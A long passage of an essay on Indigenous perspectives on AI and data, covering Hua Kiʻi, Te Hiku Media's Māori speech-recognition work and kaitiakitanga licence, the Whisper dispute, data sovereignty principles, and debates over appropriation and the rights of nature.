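During the residency, six participants built Hua Kiʻi, a phone app that gives the Hawaiian word for an object the user photographs. The name combines "hua", which means "word" or "fruit", and "kiʻi", which means "image" or "pick". The all-Indigenous team chose Hawaiian out of respect for its hosts. Its two Hawaiian speakers, Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, worked on the app from the first idea. They were more used to joining such projects at the end, as consultants who add a stamp of authenticity.

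The team had only a week, which was too short to train its own image-recognition model, so it used a free one that recognised 90 kinds of object and labelled them in English. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, matched the labels to an online dictionary, and the two speakers corrected the results. Hawaiian had no word for "ski" and several for "backpack". When the speakers asked about "backpack" on social media, they found that people from the eastern islands preferred different words from people in the west. Good protocol within the team improved the dictionary, but it couldn't change which objects the borrowed model recognised. The app could name a fire hydrant but not the things that matter most in Hawaiian life, and its makers admitted that it was an English app with a "veneer of Hawaiian".

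Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar, has planned a virtual-reality experience in which a player in dark water may meet an Eel Elder, an AI that offers short teachings in Basque. Her people have lived with eels for over a thousand years, but overharvesting and climate change now threaten the eels. The system takes account of the season, the phase of the moon and where the player is, and the eel will not teach if the time is wrong. If a player tries to force a lesson, the eel shakes its head and swims off. If a player quits without taking leave properly, it may not appear next time.

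An AI that makes people wait would differ sharply from most commercial AI, which answers whenever a customer asks. Brown's design also combines the two proposals, because she wants players to care for living eels and to treat the AI eel as kin in its own right. These aims could conflict, since she describes the digital eels as an afterlife in case the living ones die out, and an appealing afterlife might make some people less anxious to prevent the extinction.

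### Building a computer like a sweat lodge

Kite's chapter of the position paper covers the sixth guideline, on materials and disposal, most fully. She wrote it in discussion with her relatives Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. Lakota people speak of doing things in a "Good Way", and Kite asks how someone could build a computer that way. Her guide is the protocol for a sweat lodge, a structure of willow poles where people pray and purify themselves in steam from heated stones. She chose it because the stones are ancestors, and computers come from stone and mineral.

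People keep the fire for someone else's lodge before they build their own, so a computer builder would first study with people who understand computing, ethics and mining. A lodge must meet a need, and the builder likewise has to explain why anyone needs the machine. The builder then lists everyone the computer affects. Kite includes the people who live where the minerals come from, those who transport and assemble the parts, the users, the surrounding environment and the raw materials themselves.

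Then the builder gathers materials. For a lodge, people cut sixteen willows and offer tobacco in return. Stover adds that sometimes they must look elsewhere rather than destroy a whole family of willows. Kite asks what the builder of a computer gives back for the metals. She says the builder owes the people involved fair wages, as a start, and owes the non-human relatives the repair of the mined land until it is healthy again. She also wants money for research into computers that use no newly extracted material and, eventually, no mined material at all.

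During assembly, the builders would offer tobacco at each step and arrange the circuits for meaning as well as function, just as the lodge's crossed willow poles form an eight-pointed star. They would take special care with the processor and memory, where they might feel the AI is located. Once the machine works, they name it and announce it to everyone on the list, so that those affected know what now exists and why. The last step is disposal. A lodge breaks down into willow, ash and crumbled stone that can return to the earth, but electronics can't, and refining their metals leaves toxic waste. The builders must therefore design the machine for repair and reuse, and they stay responsible for it after it stops working.

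Kite says that some of this isn't possible yet, and that some would require a radical change in how technology companies operate. She doesn't ask anyone to think of a computer as sacred. Much of her list overlaps with what campaigners for fair mining and the right to repair already want, but kinship with stones seems to add some obligations. If the ore is a relative, the builder has to ask whether to take it at all before asking what to pay for it, and has to repair the land even where nobody lives close enough to complain. A company could easily adopt the cheap tobacco offering and skip the expensive repair, but Kite's protocol calls for both.

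### Abdilla's Country Centred Design

Angie Abdilla, a palawa-trawlwoolway designer whose firm Old Ways, New co-founded the working group, thought the next stage should be regional. Her method, Country Centred Design, is an alternative to design that puts human users first. Aboriginal Australians use "Country" for the land they belong to, along with its waters, living things and law. The method has four cycles. In the culture cycle, a team forms relationships with the custodians of a place and works under their authority. In the research cycle, it studies how Country and its people have solved similar problems over a very long time. The third cycle is strategy, and the team decides what form the technology will take, such as a chatbot, only in the fourth.

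Abdilla and other Aboriginal researchers tried the method on AI in an online workshop in March 2021. *Out of the Black Box*, by Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, describes an experiment with genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for solutions to a problem by combining pairs of candidates over many generations. The candidates tend to become too alike, which stalls the search. Aboriginal marriage rules had kept small populations genetically healthy for millennia, so the team turned one member's kinship system into a rule for which candidates could pair. For example, a male from group 1 could pair only with a female from group 4, and their offspring would be a male of group 4 or a female of group 2.

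Non-Indigenous programmers ran the test while the team watched to see what would go wrong. The programmers left out death, so the population grew until they had to cull it. When they kept the fittest candidates, whole clans died out and were replaced with random newcomers. The rule then did no better than random selection. In another attempt, each clan had its own territory on a graph and candidates expired after three generations. That failed because nobody could set the birth rate. Birth rates are women's business in the kinship system, and only a man was briefing the programmers.

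Abdilla and colleagues conclude that Indigenous knowledge stops working once removed from the land and the wider system around it. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They had predicted failure unless Indigenous people made the decisions, but they didn't run a version in which Indigenous people did. Perhaps a marriage rule is no better than other rules at this sort of search.

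A more useful product of the workshop was a procedure for turning an ethic into a standard, then a protocol and finally code. In many Aboriginal kinship systems, people must avoid speaking directly to their in-laws. This gave the team the idea for software that automatically holds back certain kinds of decisions until a qualified person approves them. The team also planned a tool to help Elders decide who may access sites and knowledge. These ideas are promising, but the workshop did not produce a working AI system.

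### Abundant Intelligences

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also led to Abundant Intelligences, a much larger research programme. Concordia University in Montreal directs it, and Indigenous-led groups elsewhere do the local work. The programme won a grant of more than $22 million, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC).

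In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) argue that AI's basic problem is a mistaken idea of intelligence. Their main example is a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence measures "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They object that this makes intelligence a property of one individual and ignores the relationships and culture that give an action its meaning. Suppose a stranger asks an AI system where a community buries its dead, and the system answers correctly. The system has achieved its goal, but the community might reasonably think that an intelligent being would have known not to answer.

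Legg and Hutter could reply that the community's expectations are part of the environment. The disagreement would then be about what designers measure in practice, and there the criticism seems fair. The three authors also point out that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson that went on to rank racial groups by IQ. This is a good reason to distrust how people have used the concept, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

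The programme has three strands. One looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge practices with AI research methods, another imagines future Indigenous AI systems, and the third builds prototypes that apply Indigenous perspectives to technical problems. By 2026 the programme seems to have produced more trained people, meetings and plans than AI systems. The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* explains that the 2024 article came out of the funding application, and describes the programme as still developing. Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi's *Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa* says the New Zealand arm's activities include mentoring, research training and sharing knowledge. The Quebec institute Mila thanked the programme in *Building on Year One*, after Mila's 2026 Indigenous AI Gathering. One group there presented an AI assistant for dental care that would also generate health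 data to benefit Indigenous communities. The project is sensible, but it doesn't test whether a relational idea of intelligence leads to a different kind of AI.

### Respecting kin and being kin

None of these projects disputes that AI should respect people's existing non-human relatives, but doing so is difficult. A designer can represent a relationship in software only by simplifying it, and Arista worries that developers "trained to code, but not trained to know" will decide how. She proposes that engineers and knowledge keepers work as equals, as they did on Hua Kiʻi, and that in time people be trained as both. Abdilla's team similarly insists on involving an Aboriginal person with the right authority throughout. Such arrangements are feasible for an app in one language, but it is much less clear whether they could work for a model with users everywhere. Lewis and colleagues admitted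 in 2018 that they did not know if frameworks like theirs would scale.

Building and running AI also harms the relatives that its builders are supposed to respect, through mining and energy use, and some critics conclude that people should give up on it. Lewis and colleagues answer that staying out would only strengthen those who already control the technology, and that people can accept some parts of AI and reject others. This is a good argument for having a say in how AI develops, but a weaker one for building more of it, because a community's own model may well run on hardware made with metals from the same mines. Kite's protocol deals with this problem better because it requires builders to establish a need first.

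Even people who attended the same workshops disagree about whether AI is itself kin. "Algorithms are not our kin", wrote Abdilla and colleagues, who compared automated systems to toasters. In their view, an algorithm encodes an opinion based on a simplified picture of the world, and the agency belongs to whoever made it. On this they sided with the IEEE, whose focus on human well-being the 2018 essay had criticised. They also imagined an Aboriginal person who comes to treat a smart fridge as a brother, and asked whether his niece would have to call it Uncle. They then asked whether the family would punish him or the fridge if it gave his yoghurt to his mother-in-law, with whom he must not exchange goods.

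The toaster comparison fits current AI systems less well than it fit the software of 2021, because current systems can carry out long tasks on their own. But the question about punishment is still a good one. If a company can say that its AI is a being with its own place in the family, the people harmed may find it harder to hold the company responsible.

Lewis and his co-authors could reply in two ways. They could say that treating human-like beings as slaves corrupts the masters, whatever the slaves are. That is a reason not to be cruel to a machine, but it rests on what cruelty does to people and doesn't make the machine a relative. They could also use Kite's point that AI is made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the stones and the mines. This is the best link between the two proposals. However, it establishes kinship with the metal rather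 than the program, and it applies equally to any other machine made from mined materials, which Kite might be happy to accept.

Kinship also carries obligations on both sides, so treating AI as kin raises the question of what people would owe it. Ashley Cordes, a scholar from the Coquille Nation in Oregon, attempts an answer in the position paper. She designed a necklace of dentalium shells, her nation's traditional currency, as a gift to AI, and she lists what AIs need, including clean data, security and a comfortable temperature. Clean data would mostly benefit humans. For example, a lending system should not take in an applicant's race, because this leads to biased loans. Keeping an AI at a comfortable temperature could conflict with the needs of a river, since data centres often use water for cooling. Families also face conflicts between relatives' needs, but here a company would own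 the AI and profit from meeting its needs.

Arista, who had helped to propose making kin with machines, wrote in the position paper that Hawaiians would be remiss if they worked on relationships with AI while neglecting those in their own communities, which colonisation had damaged. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group leaves each community to decide, by its own protocols, whether to accept an AI as kin. A company therefore can't make its assistant kin by declaring it so. But it can study how its product affects a particular river, and the people who count that river as a relative, before any community decides whether the assistant is kin.

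## How has kaitiakitanga been applied to data and language models?

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, regards itself as the kaitiaki, not the owner, of its recordings of elders, much as a hapū is the kaitiaki of its harbour. It has trained speech-recognition models on the recordings, written licences that control who may use the models, and refused to release the data.

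### From harbours to recordings

Te Hiku Media (2022), a station that belongs to five iwi, argues in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that people associate kaitiakitanga with conservation largely because of the Resource Management Act, and that the idea is wider than that. Kaitiaki look after things they are related to, which can include recordings. A tape of an elder talking about her childhood is connected to her ancestors, her home district and its way of speaking, and descendants who may want to hear her. Te Hiku counts the speakers, their ties to the station and their whakapapa as part of the data, and whakapapa was used to store information long before databases existed.

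In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig makes the stronger claim that information is a living taonga (a treasure) with mauri, whakapapa and tapu. As with similar claims about rivers, a listener can take this literally, as a metaphor or as a guide to conduct. The case for special care holds under any of these readings, because governments suppressed the Māori language, te reo, for decades and only about 71,000 people now speak it fluently.

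Te Hiku takes this to mean that it must manage the data by tikanga, respect the mana of the people it came from and return any benefit to them. It must also pass the language on, so locking the recordings away would be a failure of care. Te Hiku warns that people who hide knowledge for fear of exploitation can end up keeping it from their own descendants. About 84 per cent of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North, so most members could hardly use an archive that was available only there.

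### Teaching computers te reo

Te Hiku began in December 1990. One early programme featured interviews with native-speaking elders on many subjects, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. By 2017 the station was digitising thousands of hours of audio, and its staff found that transcribing native speakers by hand was very slow. In 2018 it won government funding to teach computers to do it.

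A speech recogniser learns from audio paired with the exact words spoken, so Te Hiku asked the public to read sentences aloud. The journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days. Te Hiku attributes this response to the trust it had built over decades, which a company new to the community would not have had. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the first model was trained on nearly 400 hours of data.

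Engineers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's recogniser went from 27 mistakes in every hundred words to ten. The training data had grown to about 5,000 hours, but the team had also adopted a better model design, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the gain. In the same year, Te Hiku gave the recogniser's accuracy as 92 per cent, according to Scoop (2024). Te Hiku doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, so it is hard to say how the recogniser compares with the best commercial systems of 2026.

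The team once held back a model that had a lower error rate than the one it was due to replace. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier models had written such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into "haka mua", which is gibberish. The language specialists would not release a model that failed on the speech of the people it was for. They accepted another new fault, a confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

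The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English audio they had added, in which an "h" sound is nearly always spelt "h". They added about 90 hours of recordings with regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further.

Te Hiku also built its own test, Te Taumata, because it distrusted FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test. FLEURS seems to have only four Māori speakers, two with poor pronunciation, reading sentences translated from Wikipedia. The most important part of Te Taumata uses four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model improved on their speech, it became slightly worse on some younger speakers and steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues accept the loss on younger speakers because the community's priority is to restore the older sound.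 That is a judgement about what the language should become, and a company optimising for the average user would probably have made the opposite one.

### The licence

Te Hiku does not release its data because it believes openness mostly helps people who already have engineers and computers. Many Māori lack these resources because colonisation held back their ability to develop them, so a large company could build on free Māori data much sooner than Māori could. Te Hiku also built its own platform for hosting recordings, partly because Google's terms let Google make derivative works from what people upload.

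The licence has several versions, for the data and for different tools. The main one for outside developers is Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the service that lets other software use its models. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the uses this licence prohibits. The table compares Te Hiku's terms with the MIT licence, the short open-source licence OpenAI used to release its speech recogniser, Whisper.

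| | Te Hiku's licences | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | People whose intentions fit tikanga and who sign a binding agreement | Anyone |
| For what? | Not surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori datasets or anything else contrary to Māori data sovereignty | Any purpose, including resale |
| Who decides? | Te Hiku | Nobody, since permission is automatic |
| Who controls data that users submit? | The kaitiaki who submitted it | Not covered |
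| Who benefits? | The source of the data, through reinvestment in Te Hiku's mission | Whoever makes use of it |
| Can the terms change? | Yes, it is a "living license" | Not for copies already released |

The ban on building datasets is the most commercially important restriction. Without it, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori video through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a competing model on the transcripts. The benefit clause is less definite. A volunteer who read sentences in 2018 gets better tools and a healthier language, but no payment.

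Te Hiku Media's terms for submitted data fit awkwardly with the older idea of kaitiakitanga. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the organisation's transcription website, whoever uploads a recording remains its kaitiaki. Recordings made in its pronunciation app, Rongo, stay on users' phones unless they choose to share them, and users who share "assign" Te Hiku Media as kaitiaki. But a kaitiaki of a harbour holds that position by descent and cannot hand it to somebody else. The terms turn an inherited duty into one that people can acquire by uploading a file or agreeing to a contract. This was probably unavoidable in a contract meant for strangers, but it means the software cannot verify whether an uploader has any real connection with the speaker.

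Advocates of open source could object that Te Hiku has made itself a gatekeeper. Another small language community might have to wait for permission to use a tool it urgently needs, and outside researchers can't check results on a private test. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) admits that its small team can't answer every request and says it gives priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters. These drawbacks are real, but open release can't be undone if someone misuses the data. With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government lab made the licence its default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

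### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Four members of Te Hiku's team, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), replied in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. According to extracts in *Cultural Case Study*, they counted 1,381 hours of te reo Māori and 338 of Hawaiian in the training data, and inferred that OpenAI had scraped these without the right to do so.

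The count may be too high. OpenAI's paper on Whisper reports that its language detector mislabelled a lot of English audio as Welsh, and the same could have happened with Māori. The objection would still hold if the real number were a tenth as large, because it is mainly about who gave permission.

Mahelona and colleagues also argued that "only Māori should be selling Māori language as a service", because others once tried to wipe the language out. They feared that governments could adapt an open model to eavesdrop on Indigenous groups. Above all, they thought Māori should make these decisions, including whether Apple's Siri should speak their language. According to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku tried adapting Whisper to te reo and reduced its errors significantly, but said it wouldn't put such a model into service. The lower error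 rate didn't make up for the missing consent, because consent was a duty and not just a preference about tools.

Someone who posts a video in te reo may be delighted that software can caption it, and may not want an iwi broadcaster to decide the matter for them. Māori institutions also take different approaches. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the Māori Language Commission, a public body, announced in July 2026 that it had worked with Google to improve the pronunciation of place names in Google Maps. The broadcaster's position and the Commission's are compatible if the principle is that Māori should decide, since Google asked and a Māori body agreed. But that principle is incomplete for a national language. A harbour has particular hapū around it, whereas te reo belongs to every iwi, and nobody has settled which iwi can agree on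 behalf of the rest.

### Principles for Indigenous data

Te Hiku's licence is one application of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their knowledge and their lands. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published six principles for it in 2018:

- **Rangatiratanga (authority):** Māori control Māori data, and store it in New Zealand where possible.
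- **Whakapapa (relationships):** records show where data came from, why and from whom.
- **Whanaungatanga (obligations):** collective rights sometimes prevail over individual ones.
- **Kotahitanga (collective benefit):** Māori gain the skills to do the work themselves.
- **Manaakitanga (reciprocity):** analysis upholds people's dignity and does not blame them.
- **Kaitiakitanga (guardianship):** Māori decide which data is tapu, and so restricted, and which is open.

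The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the international counterpart. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles supplement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A biologist following FAIR would put a river's eel counts online in a standard format. If she also followed CARE, she would ask whether the river's people agreed to this and what they gain from it.

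Sometimes the data describes people's non-human relatives. Kukutai reports that three iwi have attached digital labels to a national biodiversity database of plants, fungi and microbes. The labels state where specimens came from and what uses their communities accept. Another iwi has labelled samples of DNA that organisms shed into the environment. The labels have no legal force, so they depend on researchers' willingness to follow them.

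Recent proposals try to give communities more bargaining power. In September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, held a meeting on Indigenous "data commons", summarised in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026). In a data commons, a community sets shared conditions for access to its data. It might let a university use recordings for a dictionary, charge a company for the same recordings and keep ceremonial songs private. The organisers are also running a six-month training and mentoring programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects. This is a small start, and none of it is binding. AIthropology Lab also points out that it involves a technology company in discussions with the communities that are supposed to set terms for that company.

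Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre near Wellington, are considering how to recover data that outsiders have collected about their land and water and host it on their own land.

### What control of data can't do

A licence binds only the people who accept it. A developer who signs Te Hiku's agreement and then builds a surveillance tool has broken a contract, but a company that collects te reo from public videos never agreed to those terms. Copyright might still protect the videos, but it has exceptions and usually belongs to whoever made them, not to the speaker's iwi. Open licences are limited too, since a Creative Commons licence does not restrict uses that copyright law already permits. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

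Withdrawing data after training is harder still. Every training recording slightly adjusts the same large set of numbers, so an engineer can't simply delete the recordings in one language from the model. The dependable way to remove a language is to train again without it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, the user mmitchell asked OpenAI to retrain and re-release Whisper without Māori. The reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had agreed, people who had already downloaded the multilingual model could have kept using it.

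Te Hiku's refusal to share its recordings also doesn't keep te reo out of commercial AI. Large general-purpose models have become proficient in the language, and if the best recordings are unavailable, developers may rely on worse ones, such as the mispronounced sentences in FLEURS. Te Hiku can reasonably answer that it never aimed for fluent software owned by somebody else. But the refusal now protects its archive and independence much more than the language itself from outside use.

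Even complete control of the training data would leave a model's values mostly undecided. A chatbot trained only on recordings that kaitiaki had approved might still tell a landowner, in fluent te reo, how to divert a stream without mentioning whose ancestor the stream is. Whether it mentions this depends largely on the developer's principles and how the developer grades the chatbot's answers. Te Hiku's specialists could correct the "haka mua" fault because they also controlled the testing and could stop the release. Kaitiaki who wanted a say in how a chatbot talks about their river would need similar authority over how the developer judges its answers.

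## When does borrowing these ideas become appropriation?

Te Hiku Media can license its models because it controls them, but nobody controls the idea that a river is a relative. An AI developer can find that idea in any good library. People still accuse outsiders of appropriating such ideas, and they mean at least four different things by the accusation.

Sometimes outsiders have taken knowledge without consent. In the mid-1990s South Africa's state research council patented appetite-suppressing compounds from Hoodia, a plant that San hunters ate to hold off hunger, without asking any San people. It agreed to share the royalties only in 2003, after newspapers had reported on the patent. Te Hiku made a similar objection to Whisper. In other cases outsiders separate a concept from the practice that gives it meaning, for instance by keeping the idea that everything is alive but dropping the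 offerings and closures that went with it. Others use Indigenous people to lend legitimacy to their own proposals, as the makers of the Chief Seattle film did. And some adopt a people's philosophy while ignoring its land claims. A city council might thank a river's people at the start of every meeting, and even quote them accurately and with their permission, while fighting their claim to the riverbank.

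### Who thought of rights for nature?

Advocates of the rights of nature often call the idea Indigenous, so the movement is a good test of the complaint about borrowed legitimacy. *Identifying Contemporary Rights of Nature in the United States* (2023), an article in the Southern California Law Review, describes the movement as "international and Indigenous-led". According to *Samantha Skenandore*, a page from Bioneers, an American non-profit that has published a guide by Native authors, the movement simply puts into law what traditional laws always contained.

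In 2020, the political ecologist Mihnea Tănăsescu compared Ecuador's constitution with the Te Urewera Act and concluded that the relation between Indigenous peoples and the rights of nature is "primarily strategic, not genealogical". He argued that Indigenous peoples have used the idea for their own purposes, but that it doesn't descend from their philosophies.

His genealogy for Ecuador starts in California. The US Forest Service had given Walt Disney's company a permit to build a $35 million resort in Mineral King, a valley in the Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued to stop it. An appeal court held that the club had no standing, or right to bring the case, because it had not shown that the resort would harm the club itself. The law professor Christopher Stone responded with a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*. Stone argued that the club was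 trying to protect the valley, so the law should let the valley sue through a human representative instead of requiring the club to show an injury of its own. Ships and companies already had standing, so this was less radical than it sounded. The club lost again in the Supreme Court, but Justice William Douglas based a famous dissent on Stone's argument.

Stone was mainly solving a procedural problem. Tănăsescu points out that it was partly an American one, since in New Zealand, for example, people can sue on behalf of the environment in the public interest. Other writers supplied more of the moral content. By 1973 Godofredo Stutzin, a Chilean lawyer, had argued that nature has interests of its own, so lawmakers can only recognise its rights, not invent them. The American theologian Thomas Berry described the universe as a single community whose members have a right to exist. The Community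 Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), an American organisation, then wrote rights of nature into local bylaws, beginning with Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, in 2006.

CELDF reached Ecuador through Bill Twist, a co-founder of Fundación Pachamama, who introduced it to Alberto Acosta, the economist who presided over the constitutional assembly for most of its work. The legal scholar Farith Simon even says that CELDF drafted the articles on nature. Tănăsescu also sees a trace of the American bylaws in Article 71, which spells out who may demand that the authorities enforce nature's rights. A town bylaw needs a clause like that, but he argues that a constitution doesn't, because anything with constitutional rights has standing automatically.

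This is good evidence of where the wording came from, but it explains less about why the assembly adopted it. CONAIE, the country's largest Indigenous organisation, was an important partner there, and the Amazonian leader Mónica Chuji chaired the committee on natural resources. Tănăsescu himself writes in *Rights of Nature*, an article in the magazine Where the Leaves Fall, that Indigenous people supported nature's rights because they hoped to gain more authority and greater rights to their territories. He adds that this has not happened.

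*Stop Burying the Lede* (O'Donnell, Poelina and colleagues, 2020) takes the other side, arguing that Indigenous peoples consistently influenced, and often led, the most transformative rights-of-nature cases, and that scholars and journalists keep underplaying this. But it also acknowledges CELDF's influence in Ecuador, and says in a note that when Indigenous peoples use the language of rights of nature, they are often trying to use Western legal mechanisms. That is very close to what Tănăsescu means by "strategic".

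Separating duties from rights resolves much of the disagreement. Duties to particular rivers and animals are far older than Stone's article, and neither side denies this. The proposal that "nature" should have rights that anybody can enforce came largely from lawyers and a theologian. Several Native American tribes have since put it into their own law. *Defending the Indigenous Rights of Nature*, in American Indian magazine, reports that the Yurok have recognised rights of the Klamath River and that the White Earth Band of Ojibwe is defending the right of wild rice to thrive. *Laboratories of the Future*, a law review article, argues that tribes had such principles in customary law long before, and criticises scholars and advocates for often failing to look to tribes for guidance. So the borrowing has gone in both directions, and a tribe that adapts an American legal device has as good a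 claim to it as anybody.

The complaint about legitimacy still applies to advocates who present all of these ideas as what Indigenous peoples believe. Resilience's *rethinking our place in nature means rethinking the law* (2026) describes many Indigenous perspectives as viewing nature as "alive and possessing intrinsic value", and concludes that they align well with the movement. Tănăsescu disputes the claim about intrinsic value. He reads Indigenous philosophies as mostly about changing relationships with particular beings, not about a value that nature has before anyone relates to it. The mistake helps advocates, because critics of a supposedly ancient Indigenous idea can appear to be attacking Indigenous people.

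### What legal personhood can cost

People who choose a borrowed tool may find that it limits what they can ask for next. Brad Coombes argues in *Nature's rights as Indigenous rights?* (2020) that this happened at Te Urewera. Coombes, whose ancestry includes the neighbouring tribe Ngāti Kahungunu, interviewed Māori negotiators, elders and land managers in the early 2000s while researching the Treaty claims. Several asked him to return after the settlement to compare what people had wanted with what they thought of the result.

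Tūhoe had wanted the land back. Colonisation had reduced their landholdings by 92 per cent. Many negotiators favoured a model from some Australian parks, in which the state returns title, the new owners lease the land back as a park, and the two sides manage it together. Some ministers and conservation officials also supported this model, and the parties had scheduled a meeting about it for 2009. The prime minister refused to take part because he feared setting a precedent, and officials hastily developed legal personhood as an alternative.

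Of the ten people Coombes interviewed both before and after the settlement, nine called personhood a diversionary tactic. Some thought it had made the old claim harder even to state. One elder said that because the forest is now a person, "forevermore we will be treated as slavers" for wanting to own it. A Tūhoe politician said that "you can't harvest, farm or develop a person". The settlement did include $170 million in cash and Crown assets, but almost all of the assets that could support businesses were outside Tūhoe territory.

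Another interviewee compared this to the Native Land Court's practice of registering disputed blocks of land in the names of long-dead ancestors, which saved it from deciding between the claimants. Often nobody was then clearly entitled to defend the land, and for decades the public used many Māori reserves as parks. The comparison isn't exact, because Te Urewera has a board to represent it. But neither of the 2014 Acts makes clear when the board must consider Ngāti Kahungunu, whose interests overlap with those of Tūhoe, so making land a legal person can still obscure a dispute among the peoples related to it.

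Coombes spoke to only 19 people, including members of a former claims committee who had reason to feel the loss of the ownership claim most sharply. Even so, the interviews are evidence against the idea that a people who regard a forest as kin have little use for owning it. One elder recalled that Tūhoe asked "Do we need it?" after it became clear they would never get ownership.

The Yellowknives Dene political scientist Glen Coulthard offers a general theory of such outcomes in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014). He argues that states like Canada once tried openly to exclude or assimilate Indigenous peoples, and now recognise their cultures while keeping control of the land. Drawing on the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon, he argues that recognition by a much stronger party comes on that party's terms, and that people who pursue it may gradually learn to see themselves in those terms. In Coombes's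 summary of the criticism, recognition gives people a cultural right to be but doesn't redistribute power. Coulthard wants Indigenous peoples to put more of their effort into reviving their own laws and practices on their land, though he doesn't rule out using the courts.

Coulthard's theory explains much about Te Urewera, where Parliament affirmed Tūhoe's tie to the forest but withheld title. However, Tūhoe also gained real power through a majority on the board. His criticism better fits Ecuador, where the constitution names Pachamama but gives Indigenous peoples no veto over mining.

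Most of the leaders who accepted these tools knew they were compromising. Gerrard Albert, the lead negotiator for the Whanganui iwi, told The Guardian in 2017 that they had "fought to find an approximation in law" for their view of the river. Coombes's interviewees explained that possums were destroying the native trees while the claim dragged on, and that elders were dying. In Ecuador, the Kichwa lawyer and former foreign minister Nina Pacari defended nature's rights as consistent with a worldview in which rivers and stones have life. Tūhoe have also reshaped what they got. The board's management plan focuses on reciprocity with the forest, and Tănăsescu thinks Te Urewera comes closer than any other case to mixing Māori and Western ideas equally.

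These are good reasons, and outsiders are badly placed to tell Tūhoe that they should have held out longer. But the Te Urewera Act is a compromise, which makes it poor evidence of what Tūhoe believe. An AI developer who consulted it to learn how Tūhoe see the forest would find purpose clauses that refer to preservation four times. By Coombes's count, the equivalent clauses of the National Parks Act, which Tūhoe had spent decades trying to escape, refer to it five times.

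### Todd on who gets the credit

In February 2013 Zoe Todd, a Métis anthropologist who was then a doctoral student, went to Edinburgh to hear the French theorist Bruno Latour lecture on the climate as a "common cosmopolitical concern". Todd (2014) recalls in *An Indigenous Feminist's take on the Ontological Turn* that this sounded to her a lot like what Inuit friends had taught her. She waited through the whole talk for him to credit Indigenous thinkers, but he never did.

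Her target was the "ontological turn", academic work on how non-humans exist and act, and on whether different peoples live in different worlds or hold different beliefs about one. She objected that its leading writers present some ideas as new when Indigenous thinkers have long held them, and then cite one another. The blog post became a journal article, *An Indigenous Feminist's Take On The Ontological Turn* (Todd, 2016), which asks how anthropology can acknowledge the Indigenous scholarship behind current trends. It went viral among anthropologists, according to Uneven Earth's *Decolonizing nature, the academy, and Europe*. Todd also argues that such discussions must take account of legal struggles over sovereignty, according to a summary quoted in Reading and Walking's *125. Zoe Todd, "An Indigenous Feminist's Take On The Ontological Turn"*.

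A resemblance doesn't show that Latour borrowed anything. He had European sources, such as James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, and two traditions can arrive at similar ideas separately. But Todd doesn't need to prove copying, because scholars are normally expected to know who made a point before them, and overlooking a whole group of those people is a failure of scholarship whether or not anyone stole from them.

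Better citation wouldn't answer every complaint. Hallowell credited the Ojibwe throughout his essay, but he identified the man who gave the famous answer about stones only as an old man. Theorists can also cite the right people and still leave out what the ideas require. When the blog Discard Studies reposted Todd's essay, an editor wrote in a note that animism comes with a set of ethics, which academic talk of living matter omits, and that anyone who claims everything is alive had "better act like it and mind your relations".

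### Kinship in principles for technology

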